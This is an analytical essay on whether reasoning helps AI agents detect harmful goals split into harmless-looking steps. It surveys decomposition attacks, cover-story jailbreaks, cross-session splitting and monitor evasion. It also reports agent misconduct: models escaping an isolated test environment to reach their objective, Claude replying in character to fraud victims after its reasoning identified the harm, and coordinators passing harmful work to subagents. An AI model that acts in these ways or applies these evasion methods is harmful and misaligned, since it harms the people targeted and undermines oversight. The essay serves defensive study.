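# Whether reasoning helps AI agents detect harmful goals spread across harmless-looking steps

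## How a harmful task can be made of harmless steps

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task over many steps. It takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next, often with little human input, whereas a chatbot waits for a new question after each answer. Each action is a tool call, such as a web search, a file edit or a sent message. The full record of the task, including the user's requests, the tool calls, their results and the agent's replies, is called a trajectory.

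Developers train agents to refuse some requests. An agent may refuse at the start or partway through a task. The timing matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent that stops at the ninth step has already carried out the first eight.

Many current agents run on reasoning models, which developers train to write out extended reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer or act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the broader technique as letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before its final answer, and reports particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. These gains do not establish whether reasoning also helps an agent notice that a series of ordinary requests adds up to something harmful.

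A decomposed task is a harmful task that someone presents as subtasks that each look harmless. An agent given one has to judge whether each request or tool call is harmful on its own (a step-level judgement) and whether the steps together serve a harmful goal (a trajectory-level judgement). It can get every step-level judgement right and still carry out the harmful task.

### A timetable and its benign twin

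Suppose a user gives an agent with web search and email the name of a woman who is not a public figure, and asks it to look up what is publicly known about her weekly habits. The user next asks the agent to arrange the results in a timetable by day and hour, and then asks it to email the timetable to someone else. The woman knows nothing about this, and the recipient has been harassing her.

Each step would pass a filter on its own. People often look up old classmates, builders and new colleagues by name. Turning notes into a table is clerical work, and the table adds no facts the user doesn't have, since the notes are already in the session. Emailing a document to a third party is routine. The search is the most suspicious of the three requests, and a filter might well block a bluntly worded version of it, but a filter strict enough to block all three would also block a great deal of ordinary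 office work. The harm comes from combining the steps, which lets a particular person know where the woman will be and when.

Suppose a man asks an agent to look up the times of his father's physiotherapy class, day centre and Thursday club, put them in a timetable and email it to the carer who starts on Monday. The father has agreed to all of it. This is a benign twin, a harmless task that uses nearly the same steps as a harmful one. An agent that refuses both tasks has become less useful without detecting anything.

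The main difference between the two is consent. The AI developer Anthropic's usage policy, as described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), prohibits "non-consensual surveillance and profiling". An agent can't tell from a search, a table or an email alone whether the person being profiled has consented. It has to infer this from other evidence, perhaps from what the user has said, although users can lie, or from what the search results show or who the recipient turns out to be.

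Researchers have tried to pin down when a task counts as decomposed in this sense. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built a benchmark of 253 tasks around four conditions:

- The whole task is harmful.
- No single action completes it.
- No subtask is a harmful instruction in isolation, yet all of them together achieve the original aim.
- The whole task is too hard for a weak model that lacks safety training.

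The last condition explains why someone would disguise a harmful task. Anyone who could complete the task with a weak, unrestricted model would have no need to deceive a strong one.

To check that the subtasks looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues gave them to three guard models, which are trained to flag unsafe text, without the parent task or neighbouring subtasks. The guards passed about 97% of them. Tasks in the benchmark average six subtasks, so if the flags were spread at random, roughly one task in six would have at least one subtask flagged (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17). Flags probably cluster on the same few tasks, which would make the real share lower. Either way, checking steps one at a time lets most of these tasks through.

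How harmless a step looks also depends on how much detail the instruction gives. Inserting rows into a database is neutral, but Kothamasu and colleagues point out that a filter readily refuses an instruction to insert a backdated row into an audit log. In the timetable example, "find her public posts" looks more harmless than "find out when she is alone". Real sequences will fall at various points between these extremes, and in some, only one step will reveal the purpose.

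### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Discussions of decomposed tasks often run together situations that put quite different demands on an agent.

In one case, the user states the harmful goal at the start, for instance by saying that the recipient wants to confront the woman when nobody else is around. Breaking the work into steps then doesn't hide the goal, and the agent only has to remember the opening message. Leading agents refuse most harmful tasks that are presented whole and undisguised. This case is a useful baseline because an agent that continues even here has a problem that better inference will not fix. A user can also state a false goal, as when the harasser's friend claims to be arranging care.

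The main subject is the case where the user never states the goal and the steps arrive one by one in a single session, as in the timetable example. If reasoning before acting helps anywhere, it should help here, because the trajectory contains all the requests and results so far and the agent can consider them together before each tool call. They may still be inconclusive, since the carer's schedule produces much the same record.

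Dividing the steps among sessions, accounts or models limits what reasoning can detect, because no agent has the whole trajectory. One agent does the search, another formats a list of times and places with no name attached, and a third sends a file. Each can reason flawlessly about its own part and learn nothing of the rest. Kothamasu and colleagues designed their subtasks to be independent in this way, so the subtasks need not share a conversation or carry any history. An agent's failure on them is therefore weak evidence about how it would reason over a complete session. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, as a human precedent. The programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them its overall aim.

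Finally, the steps may combine to cause harm that nobody intends. A charity coordinator might ask an agent to collect the times of volunteers' home visits, put them in a rota and post the rota on a public page. The page would then reveal when frail people are at home alone. The agent has to foresee this consequence, since the coordinator has no harmful goal for it to infer.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) comes close to this last case. It tests agents that operate a computer for a user whose instructions are harmless, while the danger is in the environment where the agent works. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the user's instruction with the full list of subtasks that a coordinating program had derived from it, and gave that list to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful test tasks that the agent carries out, rose from 27.9% to 79.1%.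 The model could see every subtask but no longer had the user's own account of what the work was for, which would have helped it see that something in the environment was wrong. An agent can evidently see all the steps without knowing their purpose, which is directly relevant to the single-session case. The paper also observes that agents seem to check for harm mainly when they first see a task and rarely check again. This matters for the single-session case too, because the first thing the agent sees in the timetable example is a web search.

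Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the technology company Cisco, cites a clearer example of missing intent. In an incident disclosed by OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, models under a sanctioned test escaped their isolated environment and broke into production systems to reach their objective, although nobody had asked them to. However, the steps included exploiting real security flaws, so the incident is a better example of agents pursuing a goal too aggressively than of harm hidden in harmless steps.

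### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known real case is an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The company estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major escalations. According to Anthropic's shorter announcement of the same name, they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

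The attackers built a framework that broke each operation into separate technical jobs and passed them to different instances of Claude. The jobs included surveying systems, testing credentials and extracting data, and each, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The instances doing them did not have the wider malicious context. They did have a cover story. The operators said that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that the work was defensive testing. (The shorter announcement tells this slightly differently: there the operators told Claude that it was itself an employee of such a firm.)

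That cover story probably mattered more than the talk of innocent-seeming tasks suggests. Unlike making a timetable, harvesting credentials and copying out a company's database are acceptable only if the system's owner has authorised a test, which owners do often enough to make the claim believable. Some instances also saw more than a small part of the operation. Anthropic describes Claude keeping track of operations over several days, sorting stolen records by their intelligence value and documenting the whole attack. It also says that the framework used Claude to break the attacks into tasks. Missing context can explain why an instance that tested a single password noticed nothing, but it is a much poorer explanation for an instance that documented the whole intrusion. The campaign is best understood as divided work combined with a false stated goal, so it overlaps only in part with the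 case of a single session in which nobody says what the steps are for.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and at the attack's peak the framework was making thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace no human team could match. Neither of the company's reports describes an instance of Claude that worked out the purpose and stopped. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations, and it later improved its automated classifiers for cyber misuse. It did not publish the attackers' prompts, so outsiders cannot judge how innocent the individual requests looked.

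### Incidents in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 review of activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 describes an Iranian actor that was building fake login pages and spyware aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the actor broke the work into ordinary web-development requests and spread it over later, smaller sessions. This is close to a natural experiment because the actor and its aims stayed the same while the presentation changed, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragmented requests.

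A group in northern Yemen that was developing guidance software for rockets and missiles also split its work over several sessions so that no single session revealed the full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but missed others. A Russia-based buyer of goods with both civilian and military uses asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, requests that Anthropic calls "individually mundane". The same user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, so anyone who read the briefings alongside the requests for quotes could see the goal.

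The surveillance cases are the most similar to the timetable. Claude refused when two units linked to Iranian security agencies asked for explicit profiling, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for the software that did the profiling. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for an operation that monitored dissent. The user tried again with a different prompt and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures including close monitoring of their movements. Splitting up the task had little to do with this second failure, since the purpose was clear enough for Claude to refuse at first and the user succeeded by persisting.

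Evidence from outside Anthropic supports this. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs from several companies' coding tools. Hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way to get past the safeguards. But in one of the most common methods, the user simply claimed to own the system in question, and the model went ahead. An agent that was excellent at spotting decomposed tasks would still be vulnerable to that method.

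In a long exchange in one of the Talos logs, a user who claimed to be testing the defences of a home network asked for a tool that floods a target with traffic. The model asked some questions and then built it. As the work went on, the user mentioned Android televisions, and it emerged that nearly 2,000 devices were involved, far too many for a home network. The model then objected repeatedly, but the user already had the basic tool.

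These cases don't show how often such misuse happens. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases over typical ones, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse it detects. The cases also leave out successful operations that nobody noticed. Anthropic separately analyzed a larger group, 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, the ability to coordinate many pieces of AI work, and no longer in technical skill.

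The incident most relevant to reasoning was a dating-app fraud. A China-based app studio advertised its service as fully human but used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters, who talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception. In a small number of the sampled conversations, including some in which a user had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but the model still replied in character.

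## What the agent can see of the whole task

In the dating-app fraud, Claude could identify the harm by reasoning because the evidence, such as a user's account of a serious illness, was in the conversation. Reasoning can only combine evidence that has reached the model.

The model's only input is its context, the text it receives each time it has to produce a reply or a tool call. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the agent's choice as a_t ~ π(· | H_t), meaning that the action at step t is drawn from the model's policy π given the working context H_t. Training shapes π, so a model may know a lot about how stalkers behave in general, but anything it knows about this user and this woman has to be in H_t.

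In the timetable example, the context could include:

- The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions of whoever deploys the agent. If it says that the agent works for a home-care agency, a timetable of someone's week is an ordinary request.
- The user's earlier requests and the agent's replies, including any stray remark about who the timetable is for.
- Tool results. The user has less control over these than over the requests, and a search for the woman's name might turn up a news report about a restraining order.
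- Stored memory, meaning notes that some agents carry over from past sessions.
- Summaries of older turns, which stand in for the turns themselves once a session gets long.

### How long sessions lose evidence

A long task can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take in. The software around the model then usually replaces the old context with a summary of the work so far, which developers call compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats the summary as a message of limited length from which the model must answer every later question. Some loss is unavoidable, and summarising a summary loses more. In a simple example from *You don't need long context* (2026), an agent that has to recall any one of a growing series of coin tosses will eventually fail, because a short summary can't hold them all.

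The kind of information a summary omits matters more here than the amount. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, which the agents saw once, at the start. The first summary dropped about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the summarisation prompt asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' statements of what to build, but about 36% of their instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which does not include the rules.

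These figures cover rules, not evidence of a user's purpose. But an agent can finish the timetable without a remark such as "she doesn't know I'm doing this", just as it can without the rules. The summary would probably omit the remark at a similar rate, unless the summarising model classed it as alarming enough to keep.

The channel through which information arrives also matters. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model complied with the request while the rule was in view, but after compaction they complied in 30% of episodes. A smaller test varied where the rule appeared. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result. It did not raise them when the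 rule was in the system prompt, which the software preserved. In the timetable example, most of the evidence about purpose would come from the user's remarks and the search results.

A capable agent can't make up for a bad summary. In Chen's tests, the model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from a DeepSeek model's, though each figure rests on only 15 runs. Shortening a history does little damage if the constraints survive. Ying and colleagues found no violations when the shortened history kept them and a violation rate of 87% when it omitted them. Prohibitions that models learn in training, such as the one against disclosing a customer's social security number, hardly weakened after compaction in Chen's tests. An agent will therefore still have its prohibition against helping a stalker, but it may have lost the one fact it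 needs to detect that it is helping one.

Some software trims the context in other ways. One method that Salle and colleagues tested clears old tool results but keeps a record of the calls, so the agent in the timetable example would still see that it had searched for the woman but not what it had found. Another deletes the reasoning traces from earlier turns before the model writes its summary. If the agent had become suspicious at the second step without telling the user, that suspicion could be gone by the ninth. For some models, the traces contain information they need later. Deleting them cut GPT-5.4's score on replicating research papers from 0.59 to 0.43, although it made no such difference to Claude Opus 4.6.

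*You don't need long context* recommends that developers store the full history outside the context and let the agent look things up. This works well when the agent knows what it is missing, but an agent that has forgotten the news report has no particular reason to search for it.

### Fresh sessions and subagents

A new session usually starts with an empty context, apart from the system prompt and any stored memory. According to *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), the separate filters that many companies put around their agents don't supply the missing context, because they judge each message in isolation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, concludes that reliably detecting a harmful aim spread over isolated sessions requires linking those sessions. The agent can't access the other sessions, so a monitor (a separate model that reads trajectories and flags harm) has to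 link them.

Delegation has the same effect inside a single task. In widely used coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a main agent can split a job among subagents. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes each subagent as working in its own isolated context with a restricted set of tools. The main benefit is that the main agent's context stays short, but a subagent knows only what the main agent tells it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which is about a benign mathematics project, describes subagents that cannot see the coordinating agent's conversation and act only on the instructions, notes and files they receive.

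Information also gets lost when subagents report back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied web research in which one model plans and another searches, and found that the searching model often failed to report that it couldn't open a page, so the planner kept asking for it. In the timetable example, a subagent might find the news report about the restraining order but return only the hours of a yoga class. The main agent, the only one with the whole plan, would then never see the report.

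Experiments suggest that delegation makes agents less safe. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* tested computer-operating agents and found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's attack success rate was 73.0% when it worked alone and 92.7% when it carried out subtasks for a coordinating model. In the experiment that gave Claude the full list of subtasks, the researchers also asked it to infer the user's original instruction from the list, then ran the agent on that reconstruction. The attack success rate was 86%, no better than with the list. Claude's reconstruction hadn't recovered whatever in the user's wording made the danger noticeable.

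The size of the subtasks also mattered. Out of 80 tasks, the coordinating model refused 5 when it had to delegate two steps at a time and 15 when it could delegate the whole job at once. The researchers think this is because describing the whole job in one instruction forces the coordinator to spell out the risky plan. These numbers are small, but they suggest that detection is most likely to succeed at the coordinator.

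Coordinators don't always use that opportunity. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), four of six models refused far fewer harmful tasks once they had a subordinate agent to pass work to. The Qwen model's full refusals fell from 57% to 18%. The GPT and Gemini models passed on openly harmful instructions in only 2% of tasks and usually rewrote the request to remove its harmful core. Their subordinates still fully carried out 37% and 29% of the tasks, respectively. By contrast, Claude fully complied with 20% of tasks when working alone, and its subordinates carried out only 4%.

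### When a fragment is no evidence at all

How much a subagent could detect, even with perfect reasoning, depends on the likelihood ratio of what it sees:

likelihood ratio = P(fragment | harmful goal) ÷ P(fragment | benign goal)

odds of a harmful goal afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If the fragment is equally probable under both goals, given everything else in the context, the likelihood ratio is 1 and reasoning about the fragment shouldn't change the odds. Reasoning can correct a bad estimate of the ratio, but it can't change the ratio itself. An agent that becomes more suspicious because of such a fragment has made a mistake that will harm its honest users.

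Suppose three separate agents handle the search, the table and the email, and each starts with an estimate of 0.1% that its request serves a harmful goal. Harassers and carers need the same table and email, so those two agents' estimates stay at 0.1%. If harassers were three times as likely as other people to ask for the search, the searching agent's estimate would rise to about 0.3%. Refusing at that level would mean turning away about 333 honest users for every harasser.

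Splitting the task can also destroy evidence that no single fragment contained. Take everyone who asks an agent to look up a person's habits, and suppose that, whatever their goal, 10% want a timetable and 10% want the results sent to a third party. Among benign users the two wishes are unrelated, so 1% want both. Among harassers, the same 10% want both. Each request alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, but the pair has a ratio of 10. An agent that saw both would have learned something, and two agents that saw one each would have learned nothing. (The numbers are invented. Updating over a longer sequence follows the same rule.)

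The limit applies to the evidence an agent has at a given moment. The agent can get more evidence by asking what the table is for, though the answer may be unreliable if the user is willing to lie.

Few real fragments have a ratio of exactly 1, and *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how close they come. The researchers split biology questions into harmless-looking subquestions and tested whether a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, could distinguish fragments of questions that models refuse from fragments of questions that models answer. The filter had an AUC of 0.60, meaning that it would rate a random harmful fragment as more suspicious than a random benign one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on similar fragments, its AUC rose to 0.76, so the fragments contained evidence that it had originally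 missed. An agent's failure to notice anything suspicious therefore doesn't prove that the evidence was absent. However, the harmful and benign fragments came from different question sets, so some of the gain may have come from the filter learning to tell the sets apart.

### Misusing a combination of safe models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that an attacker can misuse a strong model that always refuses harmful requests by combining it with a weak model that doesn't. Many harmful tasks have a part that is difficult but harmless and a part that is easy but harmful. The attacker gives the difficult part to the strong model and the harmful part to the weak one.

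In one experiment, the goal was to produce code that did a given job but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote honest code for the job, and the open model Llama 2 70B then added the flaw. The combination succeeded in 43% of 300 test cases. Claude alone never succeeded, because it refused. Llama alone succeeded 2% of the time in a single attempt and 3% when it did both stages, so dividing the work was not enough without the stronger model. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B as the weak model, from 24% alone to 50% with Claude.

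In a second design, the weak model thought up related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples for the original task. No human had to decide where to divide the task. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, this design raised the success rate of the open model Mixtral 8x7B from 11% to 22%.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and a language model wrote the test tasks. All the models are also long out of date. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact percentages or the particular models. An honest developer and a saboteur would send Claude the same request for sound code, so the likelihood ratio is at or very near 1, and a reasoning model given that request would have no more evidence than Claude 3 Opus had. In the automated design, the related tasks might reveal a little about the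 goal.

Kothamasu and colleagues found a similar result with current agents and no weak model. Six of their seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88% and 96% of the harmful tasks when given the whole task at once. When the same tasks were split into subtasks and the conversation history was cleared after each one, those agents refused at least one subtask in only 6% to 17% of tasks. The success rate of attacks on these six agents rose from under 3% to between 43% and 68%. Most of the attacks that still failed did so because the agents made mistakes operating the software.

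In this comparison, the agents lost both the harmful wording and the history. *Magnet* (2026) can separate these effects because it presents the same goals in one request, over many turns of one conversation, and across independent agents that share nothing. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of losing the history. *Magnet* reports that splitting a goal across sessions works against some models, but doesn't claim that it always does. The study also had to distinguish refusals from failures caused by too little context, so hiding the goal can leave an agent unable to do the attacker's work.

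Monitors have the same limit as agents. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a monitor that caught nearly every decomposed task within a single context caught only 20% when the attackers spread the steps over separate accounts. Pooling a user's history helps, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that this requires knowing which accounts belong to the same user.

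### Harmful information from permitted answers

The attacker in Jones and colleagues' experiments wants a finished product. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, consider one who wants to know something, asks only permitted questions and infers the forbidden answer from the replies. The likelihood ratio measures what the model learns about the user from the questions. Glukhov and colleagues measure what the user learns from the answers:

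leakage = p_after × log(p_after ÷ p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the attacker's confidence in the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchange. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 10% to 90% the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p_after gives the first rise a hundred times the weight of the second, which is sensible because only the first leaves the attacker nearly certain.

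In a test on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, a small attacking model put harmless-looking subquestions to a larger model with a safety filter on its inputs and outputs. The same attacker also used PAIR, an automated method of searching for a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. With Mistral 7B as the attacker on the biology questions, average leakage was 0.95 for the subquestions and 0.43 for PAIR, and the subquestions set off the filter less than a third as often as PAIR did. The subquestions leaked more in all four pairings of attacker and larger model, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

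If a provider limits the expected leakage of each reply to ε, even against the worst attacker it allows for, the formal results guarantee that total leakage over k questions is at most kε plus a term for the dependence between replies. That term is zero if the replies are deterministic, or independent once the attacker's prior beliefs are fixed. The result assumes that the attacker can ask each question in a separate context, so the defence can't take earlier questions into account. It also assumes that the provider can specify the forbidden knowledge and the range of beliefs attackers might start with, and can cap the number of questions.

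One defence that meets the guarantee gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something useless, such as a blank reply. The value of t is ε divided by the most that any single reply could leak, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a reply can leak at most 0.5 and the provider will tolerate a total leak of 0.5 over ten questions. If the replies are independent, ε is 0.05 for each question and t is 0.1. Honest users then get a real answer one time in ten, so the model is a tenth as useful to them on those questions. If the limit were 100 questions, the model would be a hundredth as useful.

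A better defence might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any defence that meets the guarantee, a benign user can learn a lot only where the knowledge they want differs from what the attacker wants, or where the reply makes an attacker more confident of something permissible. A biology student whose questions overlap with the forbidden ones will therefore learn less.

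A worst-case guarantee requires this, but a provider willing to accept some risk can give up less. The multiplication by k also comes from judging each question separately. An agent that can see the whole session could answer nine questions freely and withhold the answer to the tenth, if the first nine gave it a reason to.

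## Inferring a goal from a sequence of actions

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from the actions they take or request. An agent needs to do this even when it can see a whole session. Some simpler kinds of reasoning can't replace goal inference because they can't distinguish the harasser in the timetable example from the son arranging his father's care.

Classifiers that sort requests into categories, such as harmful or safe, can take the user's purpose into account. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trained safety classifiers to state the user's intent, which improved their classifications. One of its prompts separates what the user literally asks for from the underlying purpose. But such a classifier judges one prompt at a time rather than a sequence of steps.

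Deduction applies a rule to known facts. An agent can't deduce that the timetable breaks a rule against profiling people without their consent, because it doesn't know whether the woman consented. Deduction is enough when the relevant fact is visible. In Chen's experiments, for example, an agent can apply the ban on emailing anyone outside the company by reading the recipient's address.

An agent could also predict what will happen if it sends the email. Whether the recipient is the harasser or the carer, they will learn where a particular person will be and when. To predict anything worse, the agent must already have some idea of what the recipient wants.

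Detection therefore requires abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to its best explanation, as doctors do when they infer an illness from symptoms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), an abductive conclusion can be false even if all the evidence is true, and a new fact can undermine it. For example, wanting to catch up with an old friend may be the best explanation for a search for the woman's habits, but a restraining order in the results would undermine that explanation.

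Abduction can also fail because nobody considered the right explanation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this believing "the best of a bad lot". An agent that thinks only of a reunion and a background check will choose one of them, however carefully it weighs the evidence. Giving each explanation a probability, and reserving some for explanations the agent hasn't thought of, is safer than accepting the best one as true.

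### Plan recognition

Computer scientists have studied this problem as "plan recognition" since the 1980s. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) says that a 1986 paper by Henry Kautz and James Allen framed most of the later work. Kautz and Allen's method takes the observed actions and a library of plans, which lists the steps towards each goal. It returns the smallest set of goals that would explain all the actions, or a list of alternatives if several would do. In Geib and Goldman's example, a computer intruder surveys a system, which could be a step towards theft, vandalism or gathering information. After that one action, the method returns all three goals and cannot rank them. Given the timetable, it would return harassment and care as alternatives.

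*A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) ranks alternative explanations of an agent's actions by probability. A set of rules uses the observed actions and a store of general facts about the world to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that influence it. Evaluating the network gives the most probable plans. When two explanations are equally simple, the network assigns a higher probability to the more common one.

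In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (Charniak and Goldman, 2013), a paper from 1989 that went online much later, the same researchers asked how much a detail should influence the conclusion. If a story mentions that Ann baked a cake and that there was a lemon in the kitchen, readers expect a lemon cake. In a real kitchen, the lemon would mean very little. Charniak and Goldman trace the difference to one number, the prior probability that two things are the same, in this case the lemon in the kitchen and an ingredient of the cake. Call it E. When the probabilities are small, their argument implies:

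likelihood ratio ≈ 1 + E ÷ P(an arbitrary object is a lemon)

If E equals the chance that an arbitrary object is a lemon, seeing the lemon doubles the probability that the cake contains one. E is higher in stories because authors tend to mention relevant things.

In the timetable example, the equivalent evidence is that the search and the table are about the same woman, and that the table is the document being sent. Removing her name from the table would hide its connection to the search without hiding any of the steps.

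A test task is like a story in that its author included each step for a reason, whereas a real session can contain unrelated requests. An agent that has learned to connect everything could therefore do well in tests but be far too suspicious of real users.

### Hidden actions and unnecessary detours

A Bayesian system needs the probability of the observed actions under each goal. Geib and Goldman derive this from the order in which an intruder can act, assuming that at any moment the intruder can take any action that earlier actions have made possible. Their program takes a partial log of actions, reports of changes to the computer system, and a plan library. It steps through the log, fills in hidden actions where the plan library requires them, and outputs a probability for each goal or combination of goals.

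In one example, the program has evidence of only a break-in and some deleted event logs. A break-in requires an earlier survey of the system, and somebody must have deleted the logs, so at least two actions went unobserved. If the program allows up to three unobserved actions, nine histories fit the evidence. It calculates that theft and vandalism are equally likely goals, and that either one combined with information gathering is much less likely.

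The same reasoning partly compensates for steps an agent cannot see. If a user starts a session by uploading a finished list of a woman's movements, the agent can infer that somebody gathered it elsewhere. But this only works for hidden steps that later steps depend on or that leave visible effects.

A plan library also has to come from somewhere, and nobody could list every way to harm a person with a search engine and an email account. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), do without one. Their inputs are the starting situation, the available actions and their costs, the observed actions, and a list of possible goals with prior probabilities. For each goal G, an ordinary planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference in cost determines how probable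 the observations are:

Δ = cost of the cheapest plan with O − cost of the cheapest plan without O

P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(βΔ))

Here β measures how strongly people prefer efficient plans. Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with the priors to give a probability for each goal.

Suppose a user searches for someone by name to learn their habits. The son doesn't need this search, because he knows which clubs his father attends and only has to look up their hours. If his shortest plan takes three steps without the search and four with it, Δ is 1. The harasser's shortest plan takes three steps with the search. Without it, he would have to follow the woman around, which might count as six steps, so Δ is −3. With β set to 1, the search has a probability of about 0.27 if the goal is care and 0.95 if it is harassment, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. The step counts are invented, but they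 show how a likelihood ratio can come from the alternatives each person has.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on several kinds of problem, including computer intrusions with an average of 15 possible goals. When given only 10% of the intruder's actions, or about two, the program ranked the true goal first in all 15 trials, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for first. When given half of the actions, it always ranked the true goal first with no ties. But every possible goal was an attack, so the program never had to distinguish an intruder from an administrator. An AI agent has to decide whether each user has a harmful goal at all.

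### How people infer goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, compared this kind of calculation with human judgement. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. The inputs to the researchers' model were the dot's path, the layout of the maze and the possible goals. For each goal, the model calculated how probable the path would be for someone who usually, but not always, takes the most efficient route. It then applied Bayes' rule to produce a probability for each goal:

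P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The best version of the model allowed the dot's goal to change along the way, and its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. A much cruder rule, based only on the latest movement, reached 0.96.

The crude rule is the maze equivalent of step-level judgement. It did well because the latest movement and the whole path usually point to the same goal, but it failed when they didn't. In some trials, the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it and then made a move that suited goals A and B equally well. Someone heading for B would have gone through the gap. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the crude rule produced about the same rating for both. An agent with a similar weakness could still get a good average score on a detection test if most of the test tasks contain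 one step that reveals the purpose.

The planning systems and Baker and colleagues' model all start with a formal description of the possible actions, and most of them also start with a list of goals. An agent built on a language model usually has neither and must rely on its general knowledge of what people do and why. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models a person's plan in a formal planning problem and asked them to name every condition that the person wanted to achieve, including some that a robot assistant had not been told about. The models could identify many of the conditions and still get many complete answers wrong. The size of the problem made little difference, although one type had more than eleven times as many possible actions as another. (Many of the Mistral and Llama runs did not finish.)

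Partial success of this kind may be of little use for detecting harm. An agent might infer most of a user's goal, recognising that the user wants a timetable of a woman's week and wants someone else to have it, but miss the harmful part, which is what the recipient wants it for.

### A worked example

Suppose again that 0.1% of sessions serve a plan to harass someone, so the prior odds of harm are 1 to 999, but that one agent now sees all three steps. Compared with users in general, harassers are 3 times as likely to look up a private person's habits, 4 times as likely to ask for a timetable and 5 times as likely to email a document to a third party. All of these numbers are invented. If the steps are independent once the goal is fixed, the ratios multiply:

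joint likelihood ratio = 3 × 4 × 5 = 60

odds of a harmful goal = 60 ÷ 999 ≈ 0.06

probability of a harmful goal = 60 ÷ 1,059 ≈ 5.7%

At that level, about 17 out of every 18 users who took these steps would be innocent.

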